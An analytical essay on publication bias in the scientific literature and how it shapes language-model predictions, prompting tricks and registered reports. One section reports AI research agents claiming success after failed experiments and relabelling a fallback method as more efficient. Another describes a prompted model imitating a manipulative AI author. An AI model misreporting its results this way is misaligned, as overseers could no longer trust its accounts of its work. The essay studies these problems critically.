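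With 220 successful examples, however, the ordinary method reached 68.5% accuracy, while the method that also used the failures reached 63.2%. For this task, about 200 more successes helped more than 748 failures. These failures were also generated by computer, whereas a second test used results from real laboratory screening. In that test, failures raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% when successes were scarce and from 87.7% to 89.1% when they were plentiful. Toniato and colleagues add that the most useful failures are reactions that gave an unexpected but chemically sensible product. A model learns very little from chemicals paired with random wrong products.

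*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tested whether language models could predict if a reaction would work at all, rather than what it would produce. It reports that most of them were too optimistic, except the Claude models. A simple statistical model trained on one laboratory's own data did better than every language model on nearly all types of reaction. Its advantage may come from training on data that reflect that laboratory's methods as well as its failures. Developers probably all trained their language models on much of the chemical literature, so the difference between developers makes it hard to blame the optimism on that literature alone. *OptimismBench* likewise found that the choice of model mattered more than the subject.

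### Agents that report success after a failure

A model can also misjudge an experiment after it has run. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a system of AI agents to take a machine learning project from an idea to a finished paper. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation, and Claude models for running experiments and writing. Three of the four projects failed. Throughout, the agents tended to report success when an experiment had clearly gone wrong, and to describe modest results as major contributions.

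Part of the problem was that the agent evaluating an experiment often read the report written by the agent that had run it and did not examine the raw output. In one project, the agents ran into time limits after completing only 1% of the training. They replaced the planned method with a simpler one and described it as more efficient. Trehan and Chopra also mention cases in which agents went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline was performing 95% below its established level. In a paper, that would be a weak baseline of the kind McGreivy and Hakim found.

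Trehan and Chopra think the likely cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. If people prefer agreeable and helpful answers, a model may learn to present results favorably. They did not test this. The training corpus could have a similar effect, because an agent writing a paper is continuing a kind of document that nearly always reports success. Researchers could give the same failed results to a model before and after post-training, and ask each version to write both a paper and a laboratory notebook entry. If both versions claimed success in the paper but not in the notebook, the corpus would be the more likely cause.

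Missing failures may also explain why models can be too confident in existing methods. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who often saw this when they worked with GPT-5 Pro on unsolved problems, although the model also suggested plausible strategies. They did not find the overconfidence surprising, because mathematicians seldom write down why an obvious approach doesn't work.

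Only one of the four projects succeeded, and it produced a paper showing that a plausible way of detecting attempts to make chatbots break their rules does not work well. Three AI reviewers and one human recommended the paper for a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 papers. So AI reviewers don't always reject negative results. But people had chosen the idea and toned down the claims in the draft, and four projects are too few to show how common any of these problems are. Newer models have also replaced the ones Trehan and Chopra used.

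### The null result gap

Chauhan argues that systems like this one will amplify the bias in the literature. The argument relies on the null result gap, which is the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that are true or that replicate. This definition wrongly treats truth and replication as interchangeable.

Despite its name, the gap measures how many published claims are wrong, not how many null results are missing. Imagine a field in which researchers test 1,000 ideas, 50 of them work, and no test gives a false positive. If journals publish only the 50 successes, every published idea is presented as successful and does work, so the gap is zero. Yet 950 failures are missing, and an assistant that had read every paper could badly overestimate the chance that a new idea will work. The gap therefore matters for someone who relies on published claims,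 but not for someone choosing what to try next.

Chauhan expects an AI system to amplify the bias by three factors, which are only loosely based on other research. For the factor of 1.4 for finding papers, Chauhan cites the TESS survey experiments, where strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones, but concedes that this isn't the same as a factor of 1.4. The factor for summarising is based on Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that some models often broadened a paper's conclusions. The factor for grading the results is based on studies in which AI judges favoured longer answers or the answer they saw first, which wouldn't necessarily lead them to favour positive results.

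Chauhan also uses the same symbol for two definitions of the amplification index. The first is the product of the three factors, which is about 2.18. The second, given later, is the gap multiplied by that product, which for psychology is 0.56 × 2.18, or 1.22. Chauhan says that the index is not a probability and that a value above 1 indicates saturation.

But the gap can't grow that much. In Chauhan's figures for psychology, 92% of published hypotheses are presented as successful and 36% replicate. Even if an AI system presented all of them as successful, the gap would rise only from 0.56 to 0.64, or by 14%. It would make more sense to apply the factor of 2.18 to the odds of a positive presentation. The share would then rise from 92% to about 96%, and the gap to 0.60. Chauhan also gives results for smaller factors, and says the main claim is only that small biases in the same direction add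 up. That is plausible, but the index adds no evidence for it.

### When machine-written papers enter the corpus

Papers written by AI systems can become training text for later models. Chauhan compares the result to model collapse, in which models trained on their own output gradually lose the rarer kinds of text. In science, the rarer kinds would include null results and failed replications.

Imitation alone wouldn't make the literature more positive. If 80% of papers report a success and a model writes new ones in the same proportion, the share stays at 80%. It rises only if something favours successes again in each round. Suppose people discard half of the machine-written papers that report a failure, which doubles the odds of a success among the rest. If each generation of models learned only from the previous generation's papers, the share of successes would go from 80% to 89%, then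 94%, then 97%.

New human papers would slow this down a lot. If people kept writing four fifths of all papers, and 80% of theirs reported a success, the share of all papers reporting a success would level off at about 82%. If people wrote only half, it would level off at about 86%. These figures come from invented assumptions, but they suggest that the danger is greatest in subjects where few people still do the research themselves.

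AI systems that run real experiments produce new evidence, but they can also produce many false positives. An agent could analyse a dataset in 100 ways overnight and report only the analysis that gave a significant result, which is p-hacking on a scale few people could manage by hand.

Chauhan also describes how machine-written papers could make weak evidence look strong. One system reads a single positive study of zelotrine, the invented antidepressant, and writes a paper recommending it. A second system cites that paper as further evidence, and a third counts both as confirmation. Each paper may describe its sources accurately, but nobody has run a second trial. People create the same problem when they copy each other's claims, though machines can do it much faster.

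Machine-written text appears to be entering the scientific record. Chauhan cites a report by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, that found 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Lee cites another detection company, Pangram Labs, which classified 21% of 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, and neither figure shows that the literature has become more biased.

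AI systems could also make the record more complete. People often don't write down their failed attempts, but software can log every experiment an agent runs with almost no extra effort. Wang and colleagues' records show that such logs can improve later predictions. Chauhan proposes a public, machine-readable database of failures. The proposal would also require researchers who use an AI system to disclose what share of the claims in its sources are negative, and whether it can read its own earlier papers. In Chauhan's hypothetical example, 8% of the claims in a chemistry system's sources are negative. Whether that is too low depends on how many of the experiments failed, which can be known only from a complete log.

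## Prompting for prestigious journals and future breakthroughs

A user who distrusts the average document can prompt a model for a better one. The prompt might begin with the journal name *Nature* and the title of a paper, or describe a celebrated paper from 2040 that settled the question. The model would then predict what such a paper contains.

There is a reasonable case for prompting a model to write as if for a prestigious journal or from the future. Leading journals choose from far more papers than they print. Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli (2008), in *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science*, cite the journals' own figures, which show that *Nature* had space for about 10% of the 170 papers it received each week and *Science* accepted less than 8% of more than 12,000 a year. A model may also reason more carefully when it imitates a careful writer, as Joshi and colleagues'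 work on truthful personas suggests. A paper from the future has even more appeal because it could contain an answer that nobody has found yet.

### Selecting for size and selecting for precision

Whether a prestigious venue helps depends on what its editors select for. Suppose each study's estimate is the true effect plus random noise, and both vary around zero with a variance of 1. If a journal prints the 1% of studies with the largest estimates, those estimates average 3.77, but the true effects behind them average 1.88. If the studies are larger, so that the noise has a variance of 0.25, the top 1% of estimates average 2.98 and the true effects average 2.38.

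In general, if v is the variance of the noise,

average estimate = i√(1 + v) and average true effect = i/√(1 + v),

where i depends only on how selective the journal is. It is 2.67 for a journal that prints the top 1% and 0.80 for one that prints the top half. Dividing one average by the other gives an exaggeration factor of 1 + v, in which i doesn't appear. With a noise variance of 1, the estimates are twice the true effects on average, whether the journal prints the top 1% or the top half.

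| Noise variance | What the journal prints | Average estimate | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top half | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 | Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| 0.25 | Top 1% | 2.98 | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | Random studies | 0 | 0 |

Prestige therefore helps if editors demand precise studies, but misleads if they look for striking results. A journal that did both would still overstate effects. In the third row of the table, the average estimate is 0.60 too high, slightly more than in the first row, even though the noise variance is a quarter as large, which takes about four times as many participants.

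The SCORE replications roughly indicate which variance is more realistic. Before any selection, this model gives a correlation of 1/(1 + v) between an original study and an equally noisy replication, which is 0.5 for the noisier studies and 0.8 for the more precise ones. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports a rank correlation of 0.43 between original and replicated effects, even though most replications were larger than the original studies. That is closer to the noisier case, but the teams replicated only positive claims, which probably lowered the correlation.

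### What leading journals select for

Young and colleagues argue that leading journals select for striking results. They compare publication to the winner's curse in an auction of drilling rights, where the company with the highest estimate of the oil bids the most and tends to overpay. They cite a follow-up of the 49 most-cited papers on medical treatments published in prominent journals between 1990 and 2004. By 2005, later research had contradicted or found exaggerated effects in a quarter of the randomised trials and five of the six non-randomised studies. All 49 papers were famous, so the gap suggests that a study's design is a better guide to its reliability than its fame is, though six non-randomised studies is a very small sample.

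The argument depends largely on the analogy with auctions. Young and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on how journals choose papers, and that economists disagree about how often the winner's curse occurs in real markets. Experienced bidders lower their bids to allow for the curse, and experienced readers may similarly discount the claims in famous papers. A language model could in principle learn to do this too, but a user who prompts it for a *Nature* abstract is asking for claims without that discount.

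*Deep impact* (Brembs, Button and Munafò, 2013) describes a common sequence in which a high-ranking journal publishes the first report of an effect, and lower-ranking journals then publish replications that find a weaker effect or none. A prompt that names the high-ranking journal would steer the model towards the first report and away from the replications. Some famous results have no replications to correct them. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* reports that only 24 of 89 highly cited studies had a replication that met its criteria.

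*Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (Brembs, 2018) reviews research on journal rank from several fields. One set of results closely matches the noisy version of the model. Among 81 studies that linked particular genes to psychiatric traits, those in higher-ranking journals were smaller and exaggerated the associations more.

The evidence from other fields is less clear. In cognitive neuroscience and psychology, studies in higher-ranking journals had lower statistical power, but power was unrelated to journal rank in a set of 650 neuroscience studies. Among 2,671 papers on animal models of disease, those in higher-ranking journals less often mentioned assigning animals to groups at random. *Nature*, *Science* and three other prestigious journals published models of molecular structures that were worse than average, even after adjusting for the difficulty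 of the molecules. But higher-ranking journals published fewer duplicated images, and two of four medical studies found that papers in higher-ranking journals met more of the criteria for good evidence.

Brembs strongly criticizes journal rankings, but his most cautious conclusion is only that a paper's reliability doesn't depend on where it appears. He also sets aside the fact that prestigious journals retract more papers, because retractions affect about 0.05% of the literature and a famous paper may have more readers looking for mistakes.

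Dougherty and Horne (2022) reached a similar conclusion from much more data in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*. They used software to recalculate the p-values of 667,208 statistical tests in 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles, and flagged those that fell on the other side of the 0.05 threshold from the reported value. The error rate dropped from about four in 100 tests in the journals with the lowest impact factors to just under two in those with the highest. (Brembs cites a smaller study of 18 journals that found the opposite.) Nearly all of the drop came among journals with impact factors below 2. Better checking may explain the lower error rate, but a correctly calculated p-value can still come from a small study whose result was due to chance.

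The significant results in high-impact journals had slightly weaker evidence behind them. Dougherty and Horne converted each significant test into a probability that the effect was real, and the average fell from about 90% to 87% as the impact factor rose. They also examined 190 replication attempts, 80 of which succeeded. Results from high-impact journals replicated less often, but the data didn't clearly favour a model with this relationship over one without it. So a journal's name seems to be a better guide to how carefully authors and editors checked the arithmetic than to whether the finding is true, which it barely indicates.

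In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments that the two journals published from 2010 to 2015. According to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, 62% of them replicated, compared with 61% of 18 experiments from top economics journals and 39% of those from three psychology journals. With only 21 experiments, the true rate for *Nature* and *Science* could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The projects also covered different kinds of experiment, so the gap between 62% and 39% may have little to do with the journals. Camerer and colleagues estimated that the real effects were on average 71% as large as originally reported.

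SCORE's 2026 results are newer, but they include too few replicated papers to rank individual journals, with an average of about three from each of the 54 journals.

### Famous papers

Prompting for a "celebrated" or "landmark" paper selects for attention more directly than naming a journal does. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared the citations of 80 papers from three large replication projects. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure.

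In a blog post, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed a message from Carol Ting, who objected to how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy classified papers in their study. They had counted a paper as replicable if one replication reached p = 0.05, and as nonreplicable otherwise, though another attempt could easily have given the opposite result. Gelman agreed with Ting, and also criticised a press release that reported 153 more citations as "153 times more".

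Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had also used a measure that avoids the cut-off, the size of the replicated effect relative to the original. A paper whose effect fully replicated was estimated to have 85 fewer citations than one whose effect did not replicate at all, but the p-value was 0.057, which weakens the case without overturning it. A reader of Gelman's blog also pointed out that if replicators choose papers that are either famous or doubtful, those papers will show a link between fame and failure even if there is none in the literature as a whole. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they used these three projects because the projects had objective rules for choosing papers.

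Other results suggest that the link is weak and varies by field. Dougherty and Horne found that citations did not predict success in their 190 replications, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports no link in psychology. In systems biology, where researchers build computer models of living cells, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that papers with reproducible models received about 30% more citations than the rest between 2013 and 2020.

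Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may lower their standards for interesting results, but their data can't show this. Another reader of the blog pointed out that reviewers needn't be lax, because surprising results are more often flukes and also attract more attention. The selection model works the same way, since its editors make no mistakes and prefer large estimates.

A failed replication seems to make a paper somewhat less famous. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the failure reduced later citations by an average of 14% over 14 years. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had found no significant change in their smaller sample. Even with a 14% decline, a model's training text would contain many later papers that treat the original finding as established.

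### A journal's name without a paper

A user who knew the noise variance v could correct for the exaggeration by dividing the model's answer by 1 + v. Young and colleagues list a similar reform, formally adjusting the claims in prestigious journals downward. But the correction works only if a real study passed the journal's selection.

Suppose a user types *Nature* above the title of a trial of zelotrine, the invented antidepressant. No trial has taken place, so no editor has chosen it over 99 others. The expected effect of an untested drug in the selection model is still zero, but a language model that accurately predicts *Nature* papers will generate one with an effect of about 3.77. Halving that gives 1.88, which is the right average for drugs with a paper in the journal but much too high for a drug with only a header.

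The prompt makes more sense if the user lets the model choose the drug. A model that has learned about thousands of trials might complete "The most promising new treatment for depression is" with a drug whose trial was published in a leading journal, and the correction would then apply. A prestigious header also does less harm when the question has a settled answer. If a user asks how kidneys filter blood, there is no new result to exaggerate, and a careful style may reduce mistakes.

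### Asking for a full solution

Prompts for breakthroughs describe something much rarer than a *Nature* paper. Hubinger and colleagues tried this with the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was no single solution, then discussed what a solution might involve.

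They then put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) in front of the same title. This time the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The sample they printed is an introduction that lists what the solution will cover, such as principles and strategies, but gives none of it.

Hubinger and colleagues say these were their first attempts with each prompt, so they didn't pick the best of many. They think the second prompt produced at least the appearance of a real attempt. But they point out that the model was only predicting an article that claims to solve the problem, which may not be its best attempt at solving it. The first answer was less impressive but better described what documents with that title contain, since nobody has a full solution.

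Bayes' rule shows how little the claim is worth when real solutions are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 attempts at a hard problem succeeds, and that 90% of the papers on successful attempts claim a full solution, as do 1% of the papers on failed ones. The chance that a claimed solution is real is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%.

Claiming a full solution multiplies the odds that a paper has one by 90, but those odds start so low that over 99% of the papers making the claim are still wrong. The result depends heavily on how often papers that fail to solve the problem falsely claim success. If only one in 1,000 did so, about 8% of the claimed solutions would be real.

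Even if only 0.9% of claimed solutions were real, they could be useful if checking were easy. A user would have to check about 112 of them, on average, to find a real one. A computer can check 112 formal mathematical proofs quickly, but testing 112 new drugs would take 112 trials. The estimate of 112 assumes that the model produces real solutions as often as the writers it imitates. If nobody has solved the problem and the model can't solve it either, every claimed solution will be wrong.

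### Adding more evidence to the prompt

Hubinger and colleagues reply that a prompt can contain more than a title. To rule out jokes and fiction, they suggest conditioning on observations that a textbook with the solution stayed online for several days, that it didn't first appear on April 1st, that news outlets reported on it, and that other sources analysed it in detail. Researchers could also add signed statements that the solution is valid. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to solve most of the problem.

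Such observations can help a great deal if they are independent. Suppose each expert endorses 80% of real solutions and 1% of false ones. One endorsement raises the chance that a claimed solution is real from 0.9% to 42%, and a second raises it to 98%.

Hoaxes and fiction undermine this calculation, because their writers can invent as many endorsements as they like. Suppose that one in 100 false claims comes from a text of this kind, which includes every endorsement mentioned in the prompt. The chance that the solution is real then changes as follows:

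| Endorsements in the prompt | Without fiction | With fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 42% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 36% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 32% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 9% |

When the corpus includes fiction, each endorsement after the second makes it less likely that the solution is real. Real experts sometimes withhold their approval, so ten endorsements out of ten look more like a story. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence that a novelist can't invent, such as cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. However, the user who writes the prompt can't forge a valid signature either. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that if the observations are too unlikely, a model may predict that the text is somebody's prompt and continue it as one.

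Ruling out human jokers also makes an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, whose players were probably outstanding people in 1990 but almost certainly computers by 2022. A model prompted for an exceptionally good piece of research might likewise predict what an AI system would write. They regard this as a much more serious problem than fiction, because that system could be a dangerous one that wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. They argue that even a weaker model's imperfect imitation of such a system could be harmful.

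When a user writes in a prompt that an expert approved a proof, the model hasn't written the proof yet, so nobody has checked it. At best, the model will write something that it predicts the expert would approve. A strong model might do this well, but the endorsement can't supply a proof that the model is unable to find.

### Dates from the future

Putting a future date in the prompt is meant to make a breakthrough more likely. A hard problem is more likely to have a solution by 2040 than it is now, so a paper from that year should have a better chance of containing one. But every document dated 2040 in today's corpora is a forecast, a story or a mistake. A model that has learned this pattern will continue the prompt with what someone today would write about 2040.

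Hubinger and colleagues think current models mostly behave this way. When they asked GPT-3.5 for text from the future, it tended to use "today" to mean the present. They also gave an earlier version of the model newspaper excerpts with different dates and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting reports of success in the US midterm elections in years without midterms, and of snow in New York in July. They conclude only tentatively that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

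Their paper originally included an example in which a future date appeared to improve an answer. They removed it after these tests because they were no longer convinced the effect was real. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may interpret dates differently.

Hubinger and colleagues propose two changes to training that might make prompts with future dates work. Developers could train a model on documents in the order people wrote them, so that it always had to predict text newer than anything it had seen. Or they could label every document with its date and web address, and use the same kind of label in prompts. Hubinger and colleagues recommend never putting a false label on a training document, so that the model learns to rely on labels. False labels in prompts would be acceptable, since a prompt for a paper from 2040 needs one.

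Training in date order would give a model plenty of practice at predicting the near future. Predicting 14 years ahead would be much harder to learn, because consecutive documents are very close in time and a corpus with 14-year gaps would provide very few examples. Hubinger and colleagues recognise this trade-off but think a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead could be a starting point for longer predictions. Even then, the model could write down a discovery from 2040 only by making the discovery itself.

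Trustworthy source labels would show that a page came from the journal's own site. A prompt with such a label would get a more accurate prediction of a *Nature* paper, but the prediction would still include the paper's exaggerated results. Labels would be more useful if they also identified where corrections appear, so that a user could ask for the replication instead of the first report.

### Testing whether the prompts work

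*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives examples in which a few words in a header change what a model writes, but it doesn't measure whether the answers become more accurate. SCORE's claims would be good for testing the effect of journal names, because researchers could compare the model's answers with the replication results. They could describe each study to a model several times, under headers that name *Nature*, a little-known journal or no journal, and ask for the size of the effect each time. They would need claims whose replications appeared after the model's training ended.

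The *Nature* header would make a model's predictions worse if it moved them up for every claim towards the originally published effects, since most of those effects shrank in the replications. It would improve the predictions if it raised them for claims that replicated and lowered them for the others. Researchers should also ask the same model for settled facts under each header, because a careful style might help there even if the *Nature* header exaggerates new results.

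Prompts with future dates take longer to test, unless researchers use an older corpus. They could train a model only on documents from before 2010, prompt it for papers dated 2024, and compare its answers with what scientists had found by then. They could also run the same questions with the date 2009. If the later date made the model's claims more confident but no more accurate, the model would be imitating stories about the future.

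## Prompting for registered reports, trial registries, meta-analyses and replications

A prompt that names a famous journal is in effect a request for impressive results. A more careful user could instead name a kind of document designed to resist publication bias. The prompt might open with "Stage 2 Registered Report", copy the layout of a trial registry, or begin as a meta-analysis of 80 studies or a replication by 20 laboratories. Each of these formats removes only part of the publication filter.

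### Registered reports

Reviewers usually judge a study after seeing its results, but they first judge a registered report before the results exist. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the procedure. Researchers send the journal their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the finished article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the data fairly. The researchers then run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check that it meets those conditions, but can't reject it because the treatment failed. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals now offer the format.

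This stops editors from choosing papers by their results. It also removes most of an author's reason for p-hacking or leaving a null result unpublished. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports. Lee reports that the results supported it in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

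Later comparisons found a smaller gap. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers from the same journal and period, on similar topics where possible, and counted every hypothesis. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ten registered reports in sport and exercise science with 59 ordinary articles, also matched by journal and year.

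| Comparison | Supported in registered reports | Supported in standard papers | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, first hypothesis | 44% | 96% | about 30 |
| O'Mahony, all hypotheses | 46% | 78% | 4.2 |
| Tsai and colleagues, first hypothesis | 70% | 86% | 2.6 |
| Tsai and colleagues, all hypotheses | 54% | 79% | 3.2 |

The last column, calculated from the percentages, is the odds of support in standard papers divided by the odds in registered reports. In the TESS survey experiments, journals published strong results about three times as often as null ones, which would triple the odds. Selective publication at that rate could produce most of the gap in the matched comparisons, but a ratio of 30 would also require p-hacking, differences in the kinds of hypothesis tested, or an effect of how the researchers chose the papers.

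Scheel and colleagues found their standard papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", and they suspected that such papers put a supported hypothesis first, which would overstate the gap between standard papers and registered reports. The matched papers, however, all came from journals that accept registered reports. Those journals may demand more rigour of every paper, in which case the matched comparisons understate the gap in the rest of the literature. O'Mahony also knew which papers were registered reports when she classified them, and the 41 hypotheses in the sport science reports came from only ten papers, so a few unusual papers could have shifted the result.

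### Are the hypotheses riskier?

Chambers and Tzavella say that researchers might save their less likely hypotheses for registered reports, knowing the journal will print any result, and that the format may attract researchers who were already careful. Many registered reports are also replications of claims that somebody doubted. Without the replications, the share of supported hypotheses in Scheel and colleagues' data rises to about 50%, so replications explain only a little of the gap.

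The *European Journal of Parapsychology* printed registered reports alongside ordinary articles from 1976 to 1992. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared the two and found circumstantial evidence that the format reduced questionable research practices. This is some evidence against the idea that riskier hypotheses explain all of the difference between registered reports and ordinary articles. If nobody can read minds, every hypothesis about mind-reading is equally false, so authors can't have kept the riskier ones for registered reports.

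Preregistration alone may not prevent publication bias, because a journal can still decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results. *Preregistration in practice* compares 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and finds no lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. Two earlier comparisons did find a lower share (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both counted registered reports as preregistered studies. A user who types "preregistered" in a prompt may therefore get a document that was selected for its results in much the same way as any other.

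Even a perfectly unbiased format doesn't show how many hypotheses are true. If π is the share of true hypotheses, the share of positive results is

π × power + (1 − π) × 5%.

A positive rate of 44% means that about 46% of the hypotheses are true if the studies have 90% power, and about 87% if they have 50% power.

Registered reports seem to be better studies. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 similar articles, half of them by the same lead authors. They rated the methods before reading the results. Registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, by a wide margin for rigour and a slight one for novelty. The comparison was not randomised, so the difference may partly reflect which projects authors chose to submit as registered reports.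 A review presented in June, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), still calls the evidence in psychology limited.

Registered reports also leave some room for interpretation. O'Mahony expected them to state their hypotheses more clearly than other papers, but found almost no difference. When a hypothesis is vague, authors can present a mixed result as support for it.

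A text predictor that continues a registered report should write a detailed plan, a justification of the sample size, and a result that, about half the time, doesn't support the hypothesis. It has few examples to learn from. Chambers and Tzavella counted 483 finished registered reports in 2021, and Tsai and colleagues screened 4,693 records to find ten registered reports. A model could easily learn that hypotheses in registered reports often fail without learning which ones fail.

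### Trial registries

Registries list trials in advance, so those that later fail appear alongside those that succeed. A 1997 American law first required registration, ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 leading medical journals had made registration a condition of publication. As Chambers and Tzavella point out, none of these reforms obliged journals to print the results, so a registered trial's outcome can still go unpublished.

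Most of a registry entry is a plan, and researchers revise it. In one entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists list randomised trials, the researchers moved the start date from September 2025 to January 2026 and the end date from February 2026 to March 2027. They also noted that they had uploaded their analysis plan to another site, five days before the new start date.

Many registry entries never get results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose sponsors were required by American law to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of the trials within the one-year deadline, and for 64% by the time of the check in 2019. Compliance may have changed since then. Suppose 64 of 100 trials have results and 32 of those succeeded. The true success rate could be anything from 32%, if all the missing trials failed, to 68%, if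 they all succeeded. Someone who reads only journals can't calculate this range, because they don't know the other 36 trials exist.

Researchers can also change their main outcome between registration and publication. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* cites work by Goldacre and colleagues (2019) as evidence that registration doesn't always prevent this. Goldacre's team compared the outcomes reported for new trials in five leading medical journals with those specified beforehand. On average, the articles correctly reported about three quarters of the planned main outcomes and included about five undeclared new outcomes per trial. A corpus that contains both the registry entry and the article at least makes the switch visible, and a model trained on both could learn to rely less on such articles.

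A language model prompted with the layout of a trial registry entry would fill in eligibility criteria, a main outcome, a planned number of participants and a completion date. It would often leave the results blank, which would be accurate because real entries often have none. The planned number of participants can be misleading, because researchers calculate it from the effect they hope to find.

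### Precise averages of biased studies

A meta-analysis combines the estimates from many studies into one. The standard method gives more weight to more precise studies. If study i has an estimate x_i and a standard error s_i, then

pooled estimate = Σ(x_i/s_i²) / Σ(1/s_i²),

and its standard error is 1/√Σ(1/s_i²). Adding studies always makes the standard error smaller.

Pooling cancels chance errors when they are as likely to be high as low, but not when a filter has pushed them in one direction. In the earlier example of small zelotrine trials, the true benefit and the standard error were both 2 points, but the significant successes averaged about 5. If journals published only those trials, a meta-analysis of 25 of them would report a benefit of about 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 5.8. The true value is far below that range. With 100 published trials, the range would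 narrow to 4.6 to 5.4.

The pooled estimate would be nearly as high if the drug did nothing. In trials of this size, the few significant positive results for a useless drug would average 4.7 points. Researchers would need about 1,000 trials of the useless drug to get 25 such results, compared with about 150 trials of the real one, but readers of the published articles can't tell how many trials failed.

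The remaining source of bias in a meta-analysis is therefore the selective publication of the studies it includes. A thorough reviewer can reduce this bias by searching registries, researchers' unpublished results and regulators' files, the last of which Turner and colleagues used for antidepressants.

### Correcting a meta-analysis

Reviewers use a funnel plot, a graph of each study's estimate against its standard error, to look for missing studies. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If journals reject null results, one side of the wide end will be empty. A funnel plot of the 25 zelotrine trials would not show whether any were missing, because they are all the same size.

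Now suppose that researchers ran trials of three sizes and that journals again printed only significant successes:

| Standard error of the trial | True benefit | Average published benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 point | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 points | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Smaller trials report larger benefits, so the plot is lopsided. One common correction fits a line through the points and extends it to a standard error of zero, where an infinitely large study would lie. With equal numbers of published trials of each size, a straight line gives a corrected benefit of 1.1 points, and a curve based on the squared standard error gives 1.8. The large trials dominate the uncorrected weighted average, which is 2.3, so the straight-line correction is further from the true benefit here than no correction. Small studies can also show larger effects without publication bias, for instance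 if they gave sicker patients a higher dose.

A selection model treats the published estimates as what remains after filtering. A simple version assumes that journals print every significant result and an unknown fraction of the others, then finds the fraction and the true effect that best fit the published results. This can recover the true effect under the conditions that Andrews and Kasy set out, but it needs a lot of data. For the 25 identical trials, the model would have to distinguish an average of 4.7 points from one of 5.0, when chance alone moves that average by about 0.2.

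Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson (2020) compared meta-analyses of 15 effects in psychology with better evidence, a large preregistered replication of each effect by many laboratories. The effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large on average, and they differed significantly from those in the replications in 12 of the 15 cases. Kvarven and colleagues also tried three corrections, including a regression of the kind described above and a selection model, but none brought the meta-analyses much closer to the replications.

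Molly Lewis and colleagues argued in 2022 that publication bias alone was unlikely to explain the gap. The gap may also arise because a meta-analysis usually combines many procedures and groups of people, while laboratories in a joint replication all follow one procedure, which may happen to produce a weak effect. Whatever the cause, the meta-analyses would have been a poor guide to the result of the next large replication.

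A predictor that imitates a meta-analysis would also write a pooled effect with a narrow margin of error, as meta-analyses usually do, without having pooled any studies. The margin would reflect the usual precision of meta-analyses rather than the uncertainty in the model's own estimate.

### Which claims researchers replicate

A replication provides new data, and a good one has a large sample and a plan that the researchers can't change afterwards. But researchers first have to choose which claims to repeat, and they nearly always pick positive ones. They prefer famous claims, and they also pick claims they doubt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Reports* describes a format in which many laboratories follow a shared protocol, and lists a stable estimate of controversial effects among its benefits.

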